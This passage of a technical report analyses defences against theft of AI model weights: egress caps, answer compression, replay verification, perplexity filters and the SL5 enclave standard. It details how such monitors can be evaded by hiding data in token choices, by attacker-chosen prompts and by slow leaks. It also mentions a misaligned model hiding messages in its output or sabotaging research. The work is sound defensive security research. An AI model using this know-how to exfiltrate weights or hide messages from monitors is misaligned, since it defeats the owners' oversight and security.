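With these numbers, a quiet theft takes one day, no longer than a theft that uses the entire channel under a cap set at the average. The owner can slow the quiet theft by adding a daily budget to the per-second limit. With a budget of 1.1 TB, the link can still run at double speed at noon, but only 0.1 TB a day is left over, so the quiet theft takes ten days. Jobs without a deadline, such as processing a company's archive, can run when traffic is low. This evens out the traffic and lets the owner lower the per-second limit too.

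The owner can test a cap fairly easily by giving a test team administrator rights on the inference servers, asking them to send out a dummy file as large as the weights, and timing them. For permanent monitoring, Redwood Research suggests splitting the light in the outgoing fibre so that several independent devices can each count the data. Some of these devices could be made by unusual processes, in case the standard hardware contains a backdoor, and could show their count on a simple display instead of connecting to the internet. Thiergart and colleagues go further and want hardware to enforce the cap.

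### Wrapping, logs and drafts

The owner can lower the cap by shrinking the legitimate output. Much of the traffic from a chat service is overhead. These services stream their answers, sending each piece as soon as the model produces it, along with a label for the receiving program. *LLM Tokens, Bytes, and Bandwidth*, a technical note, gives an example from Anthropic's interface in which delivering the five letters of "Hello" takes about 100 bytes. At that rate, an answer of 2,000 tokens, or 8 kB of text, grows to 200 kB. Encryption and packet headers add roughly 70 bytes per piece if each piece travels in its own packet.

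A cluster that sent half a trillion tokens a day in this form would need a cap of at least 50 TB a day, before counting packet headers. Under that cap, a thief could take a terabyte in half an hour.

Larger pieces waste less space on labels. *The Tokens-Per-Second SLO Your Provider Met By Chunking Smaller* (2026), an engineer's blog post, explains that four tokens need four labels when sent separately but only one when sent together. Adding the labels outside the boundary is better still. The cluster sends bare tokens to a gateway, which wraps them and streams them to the user. Greenblatt suggests that the cluster collect ten tokens from each of 128 requests and send them as one message, which makes the stream only slightly less smooth for the user. At his optimistic 0.1 bits per token, the message would contain 128 bits of text. The headers of an ordinary TCP packet are 320 bits long, so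 he assumes that the owner would write a new protocol.

Logs can be larger than the answers. If a monitoring service outside the boundary receives a transcript of every request, the prompts leave the cluster too. For a typical OpenRouter request, this adds 6,400 tokens to the 400 that the user receives, so the outbound traffic is seventeen times what it would be without logging. The owner can avoid this by storing the transcripts and running the monitoring models inside the boundary, and sending out only error counts and the few conversations that need human review.

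Some services generate several answers and pick the best, and the rejected drafts can also stay inside the cluster. A company's own researchers are often heavy users of its models, and Greenblatt suggests they work on machines next to the inference cluster, in an intermediate zone with its own upload limit. Their experiments could then use the model intensively while sending only the results across the outer boundary.

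Sound, images and video are harder to fit under a cap than text. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* compares a user who receives ten pages of text a day with one who also listens to half an hour of generated speech. The ten pages are about 30 kB, while the speech, at a modest-quality 24 kbit/s, is 5.4 MB, or 180 times as much. An owner who could tolerate the theft of the speech or image generator's weights could run the generator outside the boundary and have the protected model send it text.

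### Compressing answers with a second model

The text that still has to leave is highly predictable, and language models are good at exploiting this. Before a model picks each token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Arithmetic coding uses these probabilities to shorten the text. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible tokens in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the part that belongs to the actual token, divides that part in the same way for the next token, and so on. At the end it sends a number that lies in the remaining interval. Likely tokens leave a wide interval, and a number in a wide interval needs few digits. A token with probability *p* costs

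−log₂ *p* bits

which is 0.15 bits at 90 percent and about 10 bits at one in a thousand. A receiver with the same model gets the same probabilities and can recover the exact text.

The strong model can't do this job, because the receiver would need a copy of it outside the boundary. Redwood Research proposes using a weaker model that the owner can afford to lose:

1. A gateway outside the boundary receives the user's prompt, gives it a number and sends both in.
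2. The strong model writes an answer.
3. A copy of the weak model inside the boundary supplies the probabilities for compressing the answer, which then leaves with its number.
4. The gateway already has the prompt and runs its own copy of the weak model to decompress the answer for the user.

Inbound traffic barely changes, since the prompts had to come in anyway. The owner needs more computing power, because the weak model has to process every answer twice. Training can improve the result by teaching the weak model to imitate the strong one and the strong one to avoid needlessly surprising wording.

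Fabien Roger ran a first test for Greenblatt's post with Pythia, a family of open models in various sizes. He fine-tuned a larger model on question-and-answer pairs, fine-tuned a smaller one on the larger one's answers, and measured how well the smaller model predicted new answers. The smaller model needed less than one bit per token, and fewer bits when both models were bigger. Greenblatt thought this approach was unlikely to get below 0.1 bits per token without further measures. Prediction was also easier in this test because the larger model always chose its most likely token, whereas commercial chatbots usually add some randomness.

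*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* tests the method on a million real conversations between users and chatbots. Rinberg and his co-authors sorted them into 50 topics and compressed the text with Mistral-7B, a small open model. For ten of the topics, they also trained a LoRA adapter so that the model could predict, for example, programming answers better than a general model would. They measured success by dividing the compressed size by the size of the bare token numbers.

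The general model reached a ratio of 0.18, and the right adapter halved this to 0.09. Since each token number takes about 15 bits, 0.09 is roughly 1.4 bits per token. Programming improved most, from 0.28 to 0.10, and role-play had the lowest ratio, at 0.05. In practice, software has to infer the topic from the prompt. It was right only 55 percent of the time, but the overall ratio was still 0.10 because even a wrong adapter had learned something about how chatbots write and averaged 0.13. On a second collection of conversations, the right adapter lowered the ratio from 0.17 to 0.10.

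An owner might do better by training the weak model on answers from the one model the owner is protecting. The bigger obstacle is that both copies of the weak model must calculate exactly the same probabilities. Different chips, or different groupings of requests on the same chip, can produce tiny rounding differences, and a single mismatch can garble everything after it. Restarting the code at regular intervals confines the damage to one block. Rinberg et al. use this technique but describe reliable decoding across different machines as an open problem.

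Users rarely need one exact wording, so the owner can also shorten the answer itself. Claude Opus solved 90 competition mathematics problems, then rewrote each solution as briefly as it could without losing the answer. Compressed with Mistral-7B, the rewrites came to 0.039 of the original solutions' uncompressed size, against 0.073 for the original solutions. The rewrites were about a quarter as long but harder to predict per character, since they lacked stock phrases such as "Step 1". Generating ten versions and keeping the smallest improved the ratio only slightly, to 0.034. Choosing the most compressible version instead of a random one changed accuracy by at most a few percentage points, but nobody tested whether the terse answers were as clear or as useful for teaching.

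### A strong model behind a weak gateway

The most extreme design in the same work, which resembles the game Twenty Questions, sends none of the strong model's text out of the cluster. A weak gateway model attempts the user's problem, writes ten yes-or-no questions about its own solution, and revises the solution using the replies. The strong model, behind a strict cap, sends only those replies, one bit each. The questions don't have to cross the boundary, because the cluster can run a copy of the gateway model on the same prompt and get the same questions.

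Each reply takes ten bits instead of the thousands a full answer would need. For the mathematics problems, where Opus wrote 1,083 tokens on average, the ratio of the ten-bit reply to the full answer is 0.0006. The fixed size also makes the cap easy to reason about, because it becomes a limit on the number of requests. A thief who controlled every reply would need 800 billion requests to get a terabyte out.

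Rinberg and his co-authors tried this with Claude Haiku as the gateway and Opus as the strong model. They took problems that Opus could solve and Haiku could not, and counted how many Haiku got right after asking Opus ten questions. To see how much of the improvement came from Opus, they repeated the test with Haiku answering its own questions. The table omits two of the eight benchmarks, which had only 12 and 15 qualifying problems.

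| Benchmark | Problems | Solved after Haiku's own replies | Solved after Opus's replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 110 | 19% | 23% |
| Algebra (MATH) | 85 | 29% | 28% |
| Geometry (MATH) | 51 | 28% | 37% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 34 | 11% | 7% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 44 | 36% | 38% |
| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 206 | 7% | 8% |

Most of the improvement came from making Haiku check its work. Opus's replies added nine points in geometry and little elsewhere, and in competition mathematics Haiku did better without them. Opus could also see the correct solution when it replied, which it wouldn't be able to do in real use. So these results don't yet show that ten bits can carry much of a strong model's ability.

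The transcripts suggest why. In 31 percent of the successful cases, Opus answered yes to every question. In the failures, Haiku often asked about each step of a solution whose starting point was wrong, or was too confused to ask anything useful. On programming tasks, it asked about type hints and edge cases and missed the bug. Allowing 100 questions instead of ten made little difference. Haiku did better on programming when Opus wrote the questions as well as answering them, solving 52 percent of the tasks, but in a real system those questions would have to cross the boundary. Some facts don't suit yes-or-no questions. A weak model that can't calculate the square root of 17 to five decimal places won't find it by asking them, so the strong model would need permission to send the number.

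When an answer fails the ten-bit test, Rinberg and his co-authors would send a compressed rewrite or, failing that, the compressed full text. These fallbacks account for most of the traffic. If 30 percent of answers fit into ten bits and the rest are compressed to a ratio of 0.10, the average ratio is 0.07, only slightly better than compressing everything.

They also sketch a layered arrangement, with stricter limits for more capable models. This makes sense if more capable models are more dangerous when stolen. But if the gateway model is already too dangerous to let anyone steal, it needs a strict cap of its own, and the extra layer adds little protection.

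### Leak times with smaller answers

The next table applies these ratios to an output of 1 TB a day. It assumes that the cap equals the legitimate traffic and that a thief uses the entire cap. The thief can also compress the file. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* reports compressing a model with 1.5 billion parameters to a sixteenth of its nominal size with little loss, and extrapolates to a hundredth or less for larger models. The last column assumes compression to a sixteenth, or 62.5 GB.

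| Form in which answers leave | Cap per day | 1 TB of weights | The same weights at 62.5 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| One labelled piece per token | 50 TB | 29 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Bare token numbers | 1 TB | 1 day | 90 minutes |
| Compressed with a general model | 180 GB | 5.6 days | 8 hours |
| Compressed with topic adapters | 100 GB | 10 days | 15 hours |
| Rewritten briefly, then compressed | 39 GB | 26 days | 38 hours |
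| Ten yes-or-no replies | 0.6–3.7 GB | 9 months to 4.6 years | 17–104 days |

The estimates in the last column are pessimistic for many current models, because the sixteenfold reduction starts from 16 bits per parameter. A model that the owner already stores at four bits might shrink only fourfold. The estimates in the bottom rows are optimistic, because the ratios for rewriting and yes-or-no replies come from mathematics, science and programming problems with short, checkable solutions. Even so, the first few steps, from labelled pieces to compressed text, multiply the leak time by 500, and lossless compression doesn't change what users read.

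Greenblatt originally hoped that lifetime output would stay below the size of the weights. At a ratio of 0.10, a terabyte a day comes to 18 TB over six months, far more than one model's weights. But if ten sites share the traffic, each sends 1.8 TB in that time, less than the "multi-terabyte" weights that Anthropic describes. A single site might therefore meet the goal against a thief who can't compress the weights much.

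But compression can make theft harder to notice. A thief who fills an uncompressed channel with pieces of the weights causes an obvious outage, whereas a gateway that decompresses the traffic would turn those pieces into fluent text, because decoding random-looking bits with a language model produces ordinary writing by that model. Users would get answers of the weak model's quality, and some time might pass before anyone suspected a theft. To catch this, the owner has to check the content of the answers, since a thief can hide data in permitted output.

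Redwood Research also suggests regularly reordering the model's neurons to make it harder to steal the model slowly. A model gives the same results if its neurons swap places along with their connections, but pieces copied before and after a swap don't fit together. The thief would have to undo each reordering without being noticed or send more data.

A cap does little against a thief who leaves the weights where they are and uses the servers to run the model without monitoring. The thief could also, in principle, use the stolen computing time to train a smaller copy, which would be quicker to send out. Greenblatt thinks this training would be hard to hide because it would occupy many chips for a long time.

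A competitor can train such a copy on its own hardware, using answers it bought as an ordinary customer. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* counts such an attempt as successful if it obtains roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and they measurably improve the competitor's model at high-risk tasks. Even if each transcript were 100,000 tokens long, the full set would take up only 2 GB when stored as token IDs. The cluster in the second row of the table sends out that much in about three minutes.

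## Checking model outputs by recomputing them

An owner can close most of the ways out of an inference cluster by keeping backups inside the boundary, bringing software in through a diode, and having engineers work on site. The model's answers still have to leave, because customers pay for them. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) notes that an owner can monitor this channel and limit its rate but can't close it completely.

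Most of the leak times calculated so far assume that a thief can fill the whole egress cap with stolen data. If the owner also checks the model's outputs by recomputing them, a thief who wants to stay undetected has to send text that could pass as the model's own. Such text has little room for stolen data, so the thief can use only a small share of the cap.

An AI company has the prompt, the model and the software, so it can work out what an answer should have been. A firm that screens outgoing email can't do the same for what its employees write. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, by Roy Rinberg and others, proposes replaying the computation for a random sample of answers.

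### How replay works

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The server then picks one at random, favouring those with high scores. vLLM, a widely used open-source inference program, adds a random number to each score and takes the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a generator that always produces the same sequence from the same starting value, called the seed. Anyone who has the model, the prompt and the seed can therefore repeat the choice.

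The scheme works as follows:

1. The server that passes messages between users and the cluster records every prompt and answer, along with the seed and the versions of the model and code.
2. A separate, trusted verification server picks records at random.
3. It runs the prompt and the recorded answer through its own copy of the model, which gives it the scores at every position.
4. It adds the random numbers that belong to the recorded seed and finds the token that should have won at each position.
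5. It rates how plausible each recorded token is, and the security team investigates if the discrepancies are too large.

The verification server checks each token given the text that came before it in the original output. If it wrote a new answer instead, a single different word near the start would change everything after it. Checking is also typically three to ten times as fast as writing, because a model has to write one token at a time but can read a finished text in parallel.

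### Why honest answers don't match exactly

A recomputed token can differ from the recorded one without any fault or attack, because chips round their results, so a total can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. It adds 4 to 1,000, gets 1,004 and rounds this to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

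A model computes its scores through billions of such additions, and their order changes from run to run. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, whose size depends on how busy the servers are. The kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the chip, may split up a sum differently for different batch sizes. Different chips and software versions also use different kernels. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its parts, other users' requests can also affect which parts a token goes through.

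The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost tied. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a large Qwen model answered the same prompt 1,000 times without random sampling and produced 80 different answers. Rinberg and his co-authors sent one prompt to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times with a fixed seed. At about 95 percent of the points in the resulting tree of answers, only one next token appeared. The figure was 99.8 percent for a small Llama model running on their own machine.

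The replay scheme scores mismatches using the method from *DiFR*, which measures the gap between the total of the token the server should have picked and the total of the token it sent. If they are the same token, the gap is zero. A small gap could come from rounding, but a large one is hard to explain innocently. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly, and the rest usually had only two or three candidates.

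The gap between an honest answer and its recomputation depends partly on the hardware. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, 99.9 percent of gaps were no larger than about 0.01 when the answers were generated and checked with the same setup on Nvidia's H200 chips. When the answers came from older A100 chips, that limit rose to about 4. For a small Llama model, the limit was 0.12 in both cases. An owner with several types of chip therefore has to match the verification server to the machine that produced the answer, or tolerate larger gaps, which would let a thief alter outputs more without being detected.

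### From plausible tokens to bits

To set a tolerance, the verification server converts each gap into the probability that rounding alone could have reversed the order:

score = log Φ(−gap / (σ√2))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the assumed size of the numerical noise. A gap of zero gives a score of about −0.7. Ortega-Fernandez and her co-authors took σ = 1 and a threshold of −5 from the 2025 scheme. With these values, any token with a gap of up to about 3.5 passes.

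The next step is to count the tokens that would have passed at each position. If only one would pass, the thief has no choice and can convey nothing. Two acceptable tokens allow at most one bit, and eight allow at most three. In general,

leak per position ≤ log₂ (number of acceptable tokens)

This limit applies to any hiding method. Without a check, a thief could choose any token in the vocabulary and so hide about 16 bits per token.

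The score alone rated about 0.1 percent of honest tokens from Qwen3-30B-A3B as almost impossible, so the scheme also checks a token's rank among the model's raw scores, before the random numbers are applied. A token that fails the first test but ranks near the top counts as "suspicious", and one that fails both tests counts as "dangerous". With the cutoff at rank eight, a suspicious token can carry about three bits.

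Rinberg and colleagues tested this on four open models with between 3 and 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, less than 0.5 percent of the unchecked capacity remained. This is a slowdown of more than 200 times, and would stretch a one-day theft to over 200 days. In bits per token, it comes to

0.005 × 16 = 0.08

or one bit for every twelve or thirteen tokens. A typical answer of 400 tokens could hide four bytes. Prompts of up to 12,000 tokens weakened the check only slightly.

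The limit could be tighter if the thief's outside accomplice doesn't know the seed. In a simplified model where 2 percent of positions have two acceptable tokens and the rest have one, the thief can send about 0.02 bits per token. This assumes the thief can't seek out prompts with more two-token positions.

The main result also depends on that assumption. In *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification*, Kezins (2026) found that the slowdown falls to between 60 and 118 times if the attacker controls the prompts. On the same 16-bit baseline, this is 0.14 to 0.27 bits per token. Kezins recommends adjusting the tolerance to how predictable the text is at each point.

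Compressing answers to a tenth of their size lets the owner lower the cap tenfold, so a thief who uses the whole link needs ten days instead of one. Compression doesn't lengthen the 200 days that undetected theft takes under replay, because replay limits what each token can hide and compression leaves the number of tokens unchanged. The lower cap is still worth having in case the replay system fails.

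### False alarms and slow leaks

The false-positive rate published in the 2025 paper is ambiguous. The abstract gives it as below 10⁻², or 1 percent, while the list of contributions gives 10⁻² percent, or 0.01 percent. If each honest token had a 1 percent chance of triggering an alarm, 98 percent of 400-token answers would contain at least one false alarm, compared with about 4 percent at a 0.01 percent chance.

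Even the lower rate is too high for an owner who wants to investigate every alarm. The 2025 paper lets the operator choose when to raise an alarm, and Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tried doing so at the first dangerous token. Within 250 answers, this rule flagged 98 to 100 percent of the honest streams. It also missed one of their simulated attacks completely, because the altered tokens counted only as suspicious, not dangerous. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, this attack had an estimated capacity of 0.12 bits per token, above the scheme's published limit of 0.08. An owner who wants that limit to hold therefore also has to act on an excess of suspicious tokens.

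Their own monitor combines weak evidence from many answers. It first learns from trusted traffic how often an honest answer contains a mismatch with a gap above a certain size. It then keeps a running number that starts at 1 and changes after every answer. Suppose at most 10 percent of honest answers contain such a mismatch. At the highest setting, an answer with one multiplies the number by 5.5, and an answer without one halves it. For an honest server the average factor is

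0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1

so the number has no tendency to grow. A quantity like this has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200, however long the monitor runs. The alarm goes off at 200. Allowing another 0.5 percent for errors in calibration, the chance of any false alarm is at most 1 percent in total. The monitor runs seven such counts with different gap sizes and averages them.

On four open models, the monitor raised no false alarms in the simulated honest streams. It caught every stream from an attacker who didn't know the seed and leaked 0.10 to 0.18 bits per token, usually within 6 to 14 answers. An attacker who knew the seed and leaked more slowly was harder to catch. Within 250 answers, the monitor always detected a leak of 0.026 bits per token from Qwen3-32B but never detected one of 0.030 bits per token from Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose honest answers have three times the share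 of mismatched tokens.

The guarantee holds only if the server was honest during the calibration period and users' prompts and the serving software still resemble those from that period. The test streams were resampled from only 250 answers per model, so detection rates on a busy commercial service could differ considerably.

### Making inference reproducible

The remaining leak exists only because an honest server can give different answers when it runs the same model with the same prompt and seed. If the answers were always identical, the verification server could require an exact match, and the choice of tokens could carry no hidden information.

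Engineers made progress on this in 2025 and 2026. Thinking Machines Lab published batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. According to *Vosti* (2026), the inference programs vLLM and SGLang soon offered modes for this purpose, and DeepSeek used such kernels in training DeepSeek-V4. But *Vosti* reports that both modes still gave different scores when its tests varied the batch size, how the server split long prompts, the reuse of earlier computations, and whether the model was reading or writing. The last of these affects replay directly, because the verification server reads text that the inference server wrote. *Vosti* describes a new inference system designed to avoid all these differences.

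Making outputs reproducible slows inference. *LLM-42* (2026) gives an example of a server handling eleven requests. When one of them needed a reproducible answer, the whole batch had to use slower kernels, and throughput fell by 56 percent. *CoRun* (2026), a more recent paper, reduces the slowdown by keeping the fast kernels and controlling the shape of the batches they process. On three large models, its throughput was 15 to 324 percent higher than that of batch-invariant inference.

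An exact match also requires both servers to use compatible chips and kernels. This conflicts with an advantage of replay, that the verification server can run simpler, slower code on separate equipment. If both servers use the same software, a flaw in it may let an attacker into both. A less demanding compromise, suggested in the 2025 paper, is for the inference server to settle near-ties by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order.

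### Cost and trust

Replay takes less compute than generation because the model reads the output tokens instead of writing them, but typical requests are mostly input, which limits the saving. The average OpenRouter request has 6,000 input tokens and 400 output tokens. If writing a token takes three to ten times as much compute as reading one, answering that request takes as much compute as reading 7,200 to 10,000 tokens, while checking it requires reading all 6,400. Rechecking everything would therefore take 64 to 89 percent of the original compute, unless the servers reuse work on repeated prompts.

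Checking a sample takes far less compute than checking every message. A service that sends out 1 TB a day in 2 kB messages handles 500 million messages. If 1 percent of them contained stolen data, the owner would need to check about 108,000, or 0.02 percent, to be 99 percent sure of including at least 1,000 that did. At that rate, a thief who fills whole messages with stolen data gets about 10 MB out, on average, before the first one is checked. That is a negligible part of a terabyte of weights, but more than enough for a set of keys. The check may also happen hours after the message has left. The owner can instead hold each message until it passes, but then has to check all of them and make users wait.

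Mathematical proofs of correct computation would remove the need for a trusted second server, but they are far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model, or about twelve days for a 400-token answer. They also offer a faster check that compares compressed records of the model's internal calculations. This check needs only a few tokens to detect that a provider has switched to a cheaper version of the model, but it doesn't show that the server chose its tokens honestly, so replay is still needed to guard against hidden data.

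Neither of the 2025 papers tested speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts several tokens and a large model accepts or rejects them. The server would have to record which tokens it accepted, and the verification server would need both models.

Replay has some value even if nobody attacks. A fault in Anthropic's service once kept the most likely tokens from being chosen for weeks, and led to Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions. Comparing outputs with those of a correct reference copy should reveal such a fault quickly.

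The records have to show what actually left the building, so the thief must not control them or be able to predict which ones the owner will check. The verification server also holds the weights, so it needs its own tight upload limit. The seed has to come from a trusted source, because a server that picks its own seeds can influence its answers and still pass the check. The scheme assumes that the owner has dealt separately with packet timing and similar side channels.

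Replay can't detect a hidden message that the model itself generates. If a misaligned model hides information in its answers, an untampered copy of it given the same prompt and seed will hide the same information, and the outputs will match. Replay also can't detect a competitor who collects ordinary answers to train an imitation of the model.

### Perplexity filters

*Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (Karvonen, 2024) proposes a simpler check, in which a small language model measures the perplexity of everything that leaves the cluster. Perplexity is high when text is hard to predict, so weights sent as raw numbers or random words would stand out. The filter needs no seeds or matching hardware, and it can run after the answers have gone out, so users don't wait for it.

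The check can also work despite many false alarms. If the owner lets through 100 MB of flagged text a day, sending out 2 TB of weights in that text would take 20,000 days.

A thief can still hide data in text that passes the filter, because honest answers are somewhat unpredictable and the filter has to accept them. In the compression tests described earlier, a general small model needed about 2.7 bits per token for real chatbot answers, so a filter set at that average can't limit a thief to less than roughly 2.7 bits per token. One reader of the proposal objected that the owner might as well compress the answers, which exploits the same predictability and sets a hard limit on bytes. The author replied that the filter helps most when the attacker controls only some of the machines and the owner can still secure the internet connection.

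Using the protected model to measure predictability doesn't solve the problem, because many different texts have the same average predictability. When Karvonen and colleagues changed the amount of randomness in a compressed model's answers, a filter based on this average could barely distinguish those answers from the original model's, but replay still could.

### One message in, one message out

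Requiring every outgoing message to match an incoming request is the easiest control to enforce, because it doesn't involve checking content. A gateway can number the requests and accept one answer for each. This stops a compromised server from initiating contact with an outside machine, but doesn't limit what an answer contains.

The rule is more useful when combined with replay, because an accomplice who sees only his own answers has to buy them. The table shows how many tokens he would need.

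| Check on answers | Bits a thief can hide per token | Tokens for 1 TB of weights | Tokens for a 10 kB secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in, one out | 16 | 500 billion | 5,000 |
| Perplexity filter | about 2.7 | 3 trillion | 30,000 |
| Replay, attacker controls prompts | 0.14–0.27 | 30–59 trillion | 300,000–590,000 |
| Replay, ordinary prompts | 0.08 | 100 trillion | 1 million |
| Exactly reproducible inference | 0 | never | never |

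At three dollars per million tokens, stealing a terabyte costs $1.5 million under the one-in-one-out rule alone and $300 million with replay. Stealing a 10 kB secret costs three dollars even with replay. These prices apply if the thief can't read other customers' answers or use their accounts.

Agents complicate the rule. If the software that runs an agent's tools is outside the boundary, each tool call is part of an answer to some request, and the count still works. If it runs inside, a single user question can trigger dozens of searches and downloads without a separate incoming message for each. The owner then has to either exempt this traffic from the rule and control it by destination, or move the tools outside.

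## The SL5 draft standard: isolated enclaves for model weights

The inference clusters described so far stay connected to the internet because they serve customers over it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) argued that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice can't defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. RAND, a US research organization, interviewed 32 experts for the report, including security staff from frontier AI companies and government. It sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and defined a security level to match each.

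A system at Security Level 5 (SL5), the highest level, should plausibly thwart most of the top-priority operations of the world's most capable cyber powers. RAND's measures for SL5 include a completely isolated network for stored weights, eight independent layers of security, and protection equivalent to that of top-secret intelligence. RAND described SL5 as "currently not possible" and expected companies to need help from the national security community. Level 3, which is meant to stop organized criminals and insiders, is much more attainable. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls for it that a company could introduce within six to twelve months.

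The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is writing a specification for SL5, the highest security level. It published version 0.1 of the standard in March 2026, and Thiergart and colleagues updated the web edition on 4 June without changing the version number. The standard's 43 controls add to NIST's general catalogue of security controls and cover only what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and vetted staff. The group wants AI companies to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

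The SL5 draft is voluntary. Its contributors include OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security, but being listed doesn't imply endorsement. NIST is working on its own guidance. According to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, NIST's draft is also voluntary, though it may later become part of government contracts. The comment period ended on 25 September 2026.

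The draft is meant to defend against billion-dollar state operations at a company whose models do most of its AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a company to earn more from internal research than from selling access to the model. If they are right, the company can afford to take its best model off the internet.

### A network inside a network

The SL5 Network is air-gapped, meaning it has no network connection to the outside world. It can extend over several data centers and offices, joined by encrypted links. Each link has two encryption devices in a row from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. Every room with access to the network must be a closed, windowless shell with interlocking doors, and at least two people with the highest clearance must be present at all times.

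This network contains the Weight Enclaves, smaller networks for every system that works directly with a protected model's weights. They host training, fine-tuning, inference and interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model. Each enclave occupies a single building and may not have a direct network connection to another enclave. The draft calls the enclaves air-gapped too, but uses the term more loosely here, because requests and new code enter and answers leave over a controlled connection.

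The enclave and the outer network have different rules for running software. An enclave runs only code that the company has tested and signed, so that the chips can check that it is approved and unaltered. Nobody can write new code there and run it immediately. In the outer network, researchers and models can run unreviewed code on confined machines. When a protected model designs an experiment, the model runs inside the enclave and the experiment runs outside, so an attacker who takes over the experiment's machine still has no access to the weights.

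Signed code can also leak data if an attacker runs it in the wrong order. For example, one approved program might copy weights into temporary memory, and another might send out the contents of that memory as an answer. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that the chips accept only approved sequences of operations, or that the company merge operations into larger programs and check each as a whole. They also want chips that can block the host server from accessing their memory. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the server's processor for this.

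### How data gets in

If researchers want to add a collection of web pages to the training data, the draft's rules on information flow (control AC-4 in NIST's catalogue, with two extensions) require it to go first to a staging area that is physically separate from all internal systems. Software there screens it for adversarial content, meaning material designed to attack an AI system. This includes training examples that plant a hidden behaviour in a model (poisoning), prompts that get a model to ignore its rules (jailbreaks), and code written to fool a model that reviews code. Images, sound, video and configuration files go through the same screening.

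If the software finds nothing, the collection can move inside. If it flags or can't process a file, the file goes into quarantine, where a person clears or rejects it.

People can check only a small part of a training set. At 4 kB a page, 100 TB of text is 25 billion pages. If software wrongly flagged one page in a thousand, it would quarantine 25 million pages, and a reviewer checking one a minute, eight hours a day, would need more than 200 working years. The draft therefore lets the company review a sample of the quarantined data, as long as the sample is large enough to show how well the detection works.

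Poisoned pages that the software fails to flag are a bigger problem, because no reviewer has to look at them. The draft's overview implies that people review all incoming data, but the detailed rule requires this only for quarantined files. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the best available defences are "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries". They require companies to invest in better detection, but list whether it is achievable as an open question.

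The design's inbound controls are much weaker than its outbound ones because an inbound filter has to predict how a text will affect a model that reads it, while the outbound rate limit only has to count bytes. Limiting the volume of incoming data wouldn't help, since a thousand poisoned pages come to only 4 MB.

The company also has to record which version of the detector screened each data set, so it can rescan old data when detection improves. By then, a model may already have learned from poisoned pages. Deleting the pages wouldn't undo this, so the company might have to return to an earlier checkpoint and repeat part of the training.

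A poisoned model in an enclave couldn't send its weights out faster than the cap allows. But it could sabotage the research it works on, or put flaws into the security software it writes, without using more bandwidth than an unpoisoned one.

### How results get out

If a protected model compares 1,000 versions of a training method and writes 10,000 tokens about each, sending out all the text would take 40 MB, while a table of the ten best results would take a few kilobytes. Thiergart and colleagues recommend reducing the output as much as possible inside the enclave by removing the model's reasoning, combining results and extracting only what the recipient needs. The model can also send out a short plan for a less capable model in the outer network to turn into code.

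The result then passes through a device that limits the outgoing data rate in hardware. The draft puts this under control SC-7(10), which covers exfiltration prevention. Anything too large for the limit must travel on encrypted physical media. The company also needs monitoring, traffic analysis and checks for steganography, but the rate limit must hold even if all of these fail.

The limit is this strict because most advanced attackers, RAND found, persist for years before anyone discovers them. At a cap of 3 Mbit/s, stealing a terabyte takes 30 days, so the cap wouldn't stop an intruder who goes unnoticed for a year. Anthropic values its own egress limits partly because they make theft easier to detect, whereas the SL5 limit is supposed to work without any detection. A software limit wouldn't be reliable enough, because an intruder with administrator rights could raise it.

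RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and feasible without much inconvenience, while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Both views can be right for different systems. A busy public service sends out so much data that its cap would have to be too high to protect the weights for long. A model used only by its own company sends out far less, and the draft's design depends on that difference.

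### Choosing the cap

Neither the draft nor *Prevent Exfiltration*, the SL5 Task Force's web page for this control, gives a figure for the cap. Under the draft, companies would choose a cap that makes theft infeasible "within acceptable time scales", given the model's size and the attackers they expect. The draft lists the specific thresholds as an open question.

If the company wants the weights to stay inside for at least a year, even against a thief who uses the entire cap, the calculation for 1 TB is

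(10¹² bytes × 8) / (365 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 0.25 Mbit/s

For 6 TB, the cap is about 1.5 Mbit/s. The table also covers shorter and longer periods, and a thief who can compress a terabyte to a sixteenth of its size.

| What the thief has to send | Cap for 30 days | Cap for 1 year | Cap for 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 TB | 18.5 Mbit/s | 1.5 Mbit/s | 0.5 Mbit/s |
| 1 TB | 3.1 Mbit/s | 0.25 Mbit/s | 0.08 Mbit/s |
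| 1 TB compressed to 62.5 GB | 0.19 Mbit/s | 0.016 Mbit/s | 0.005 Mbit/s |

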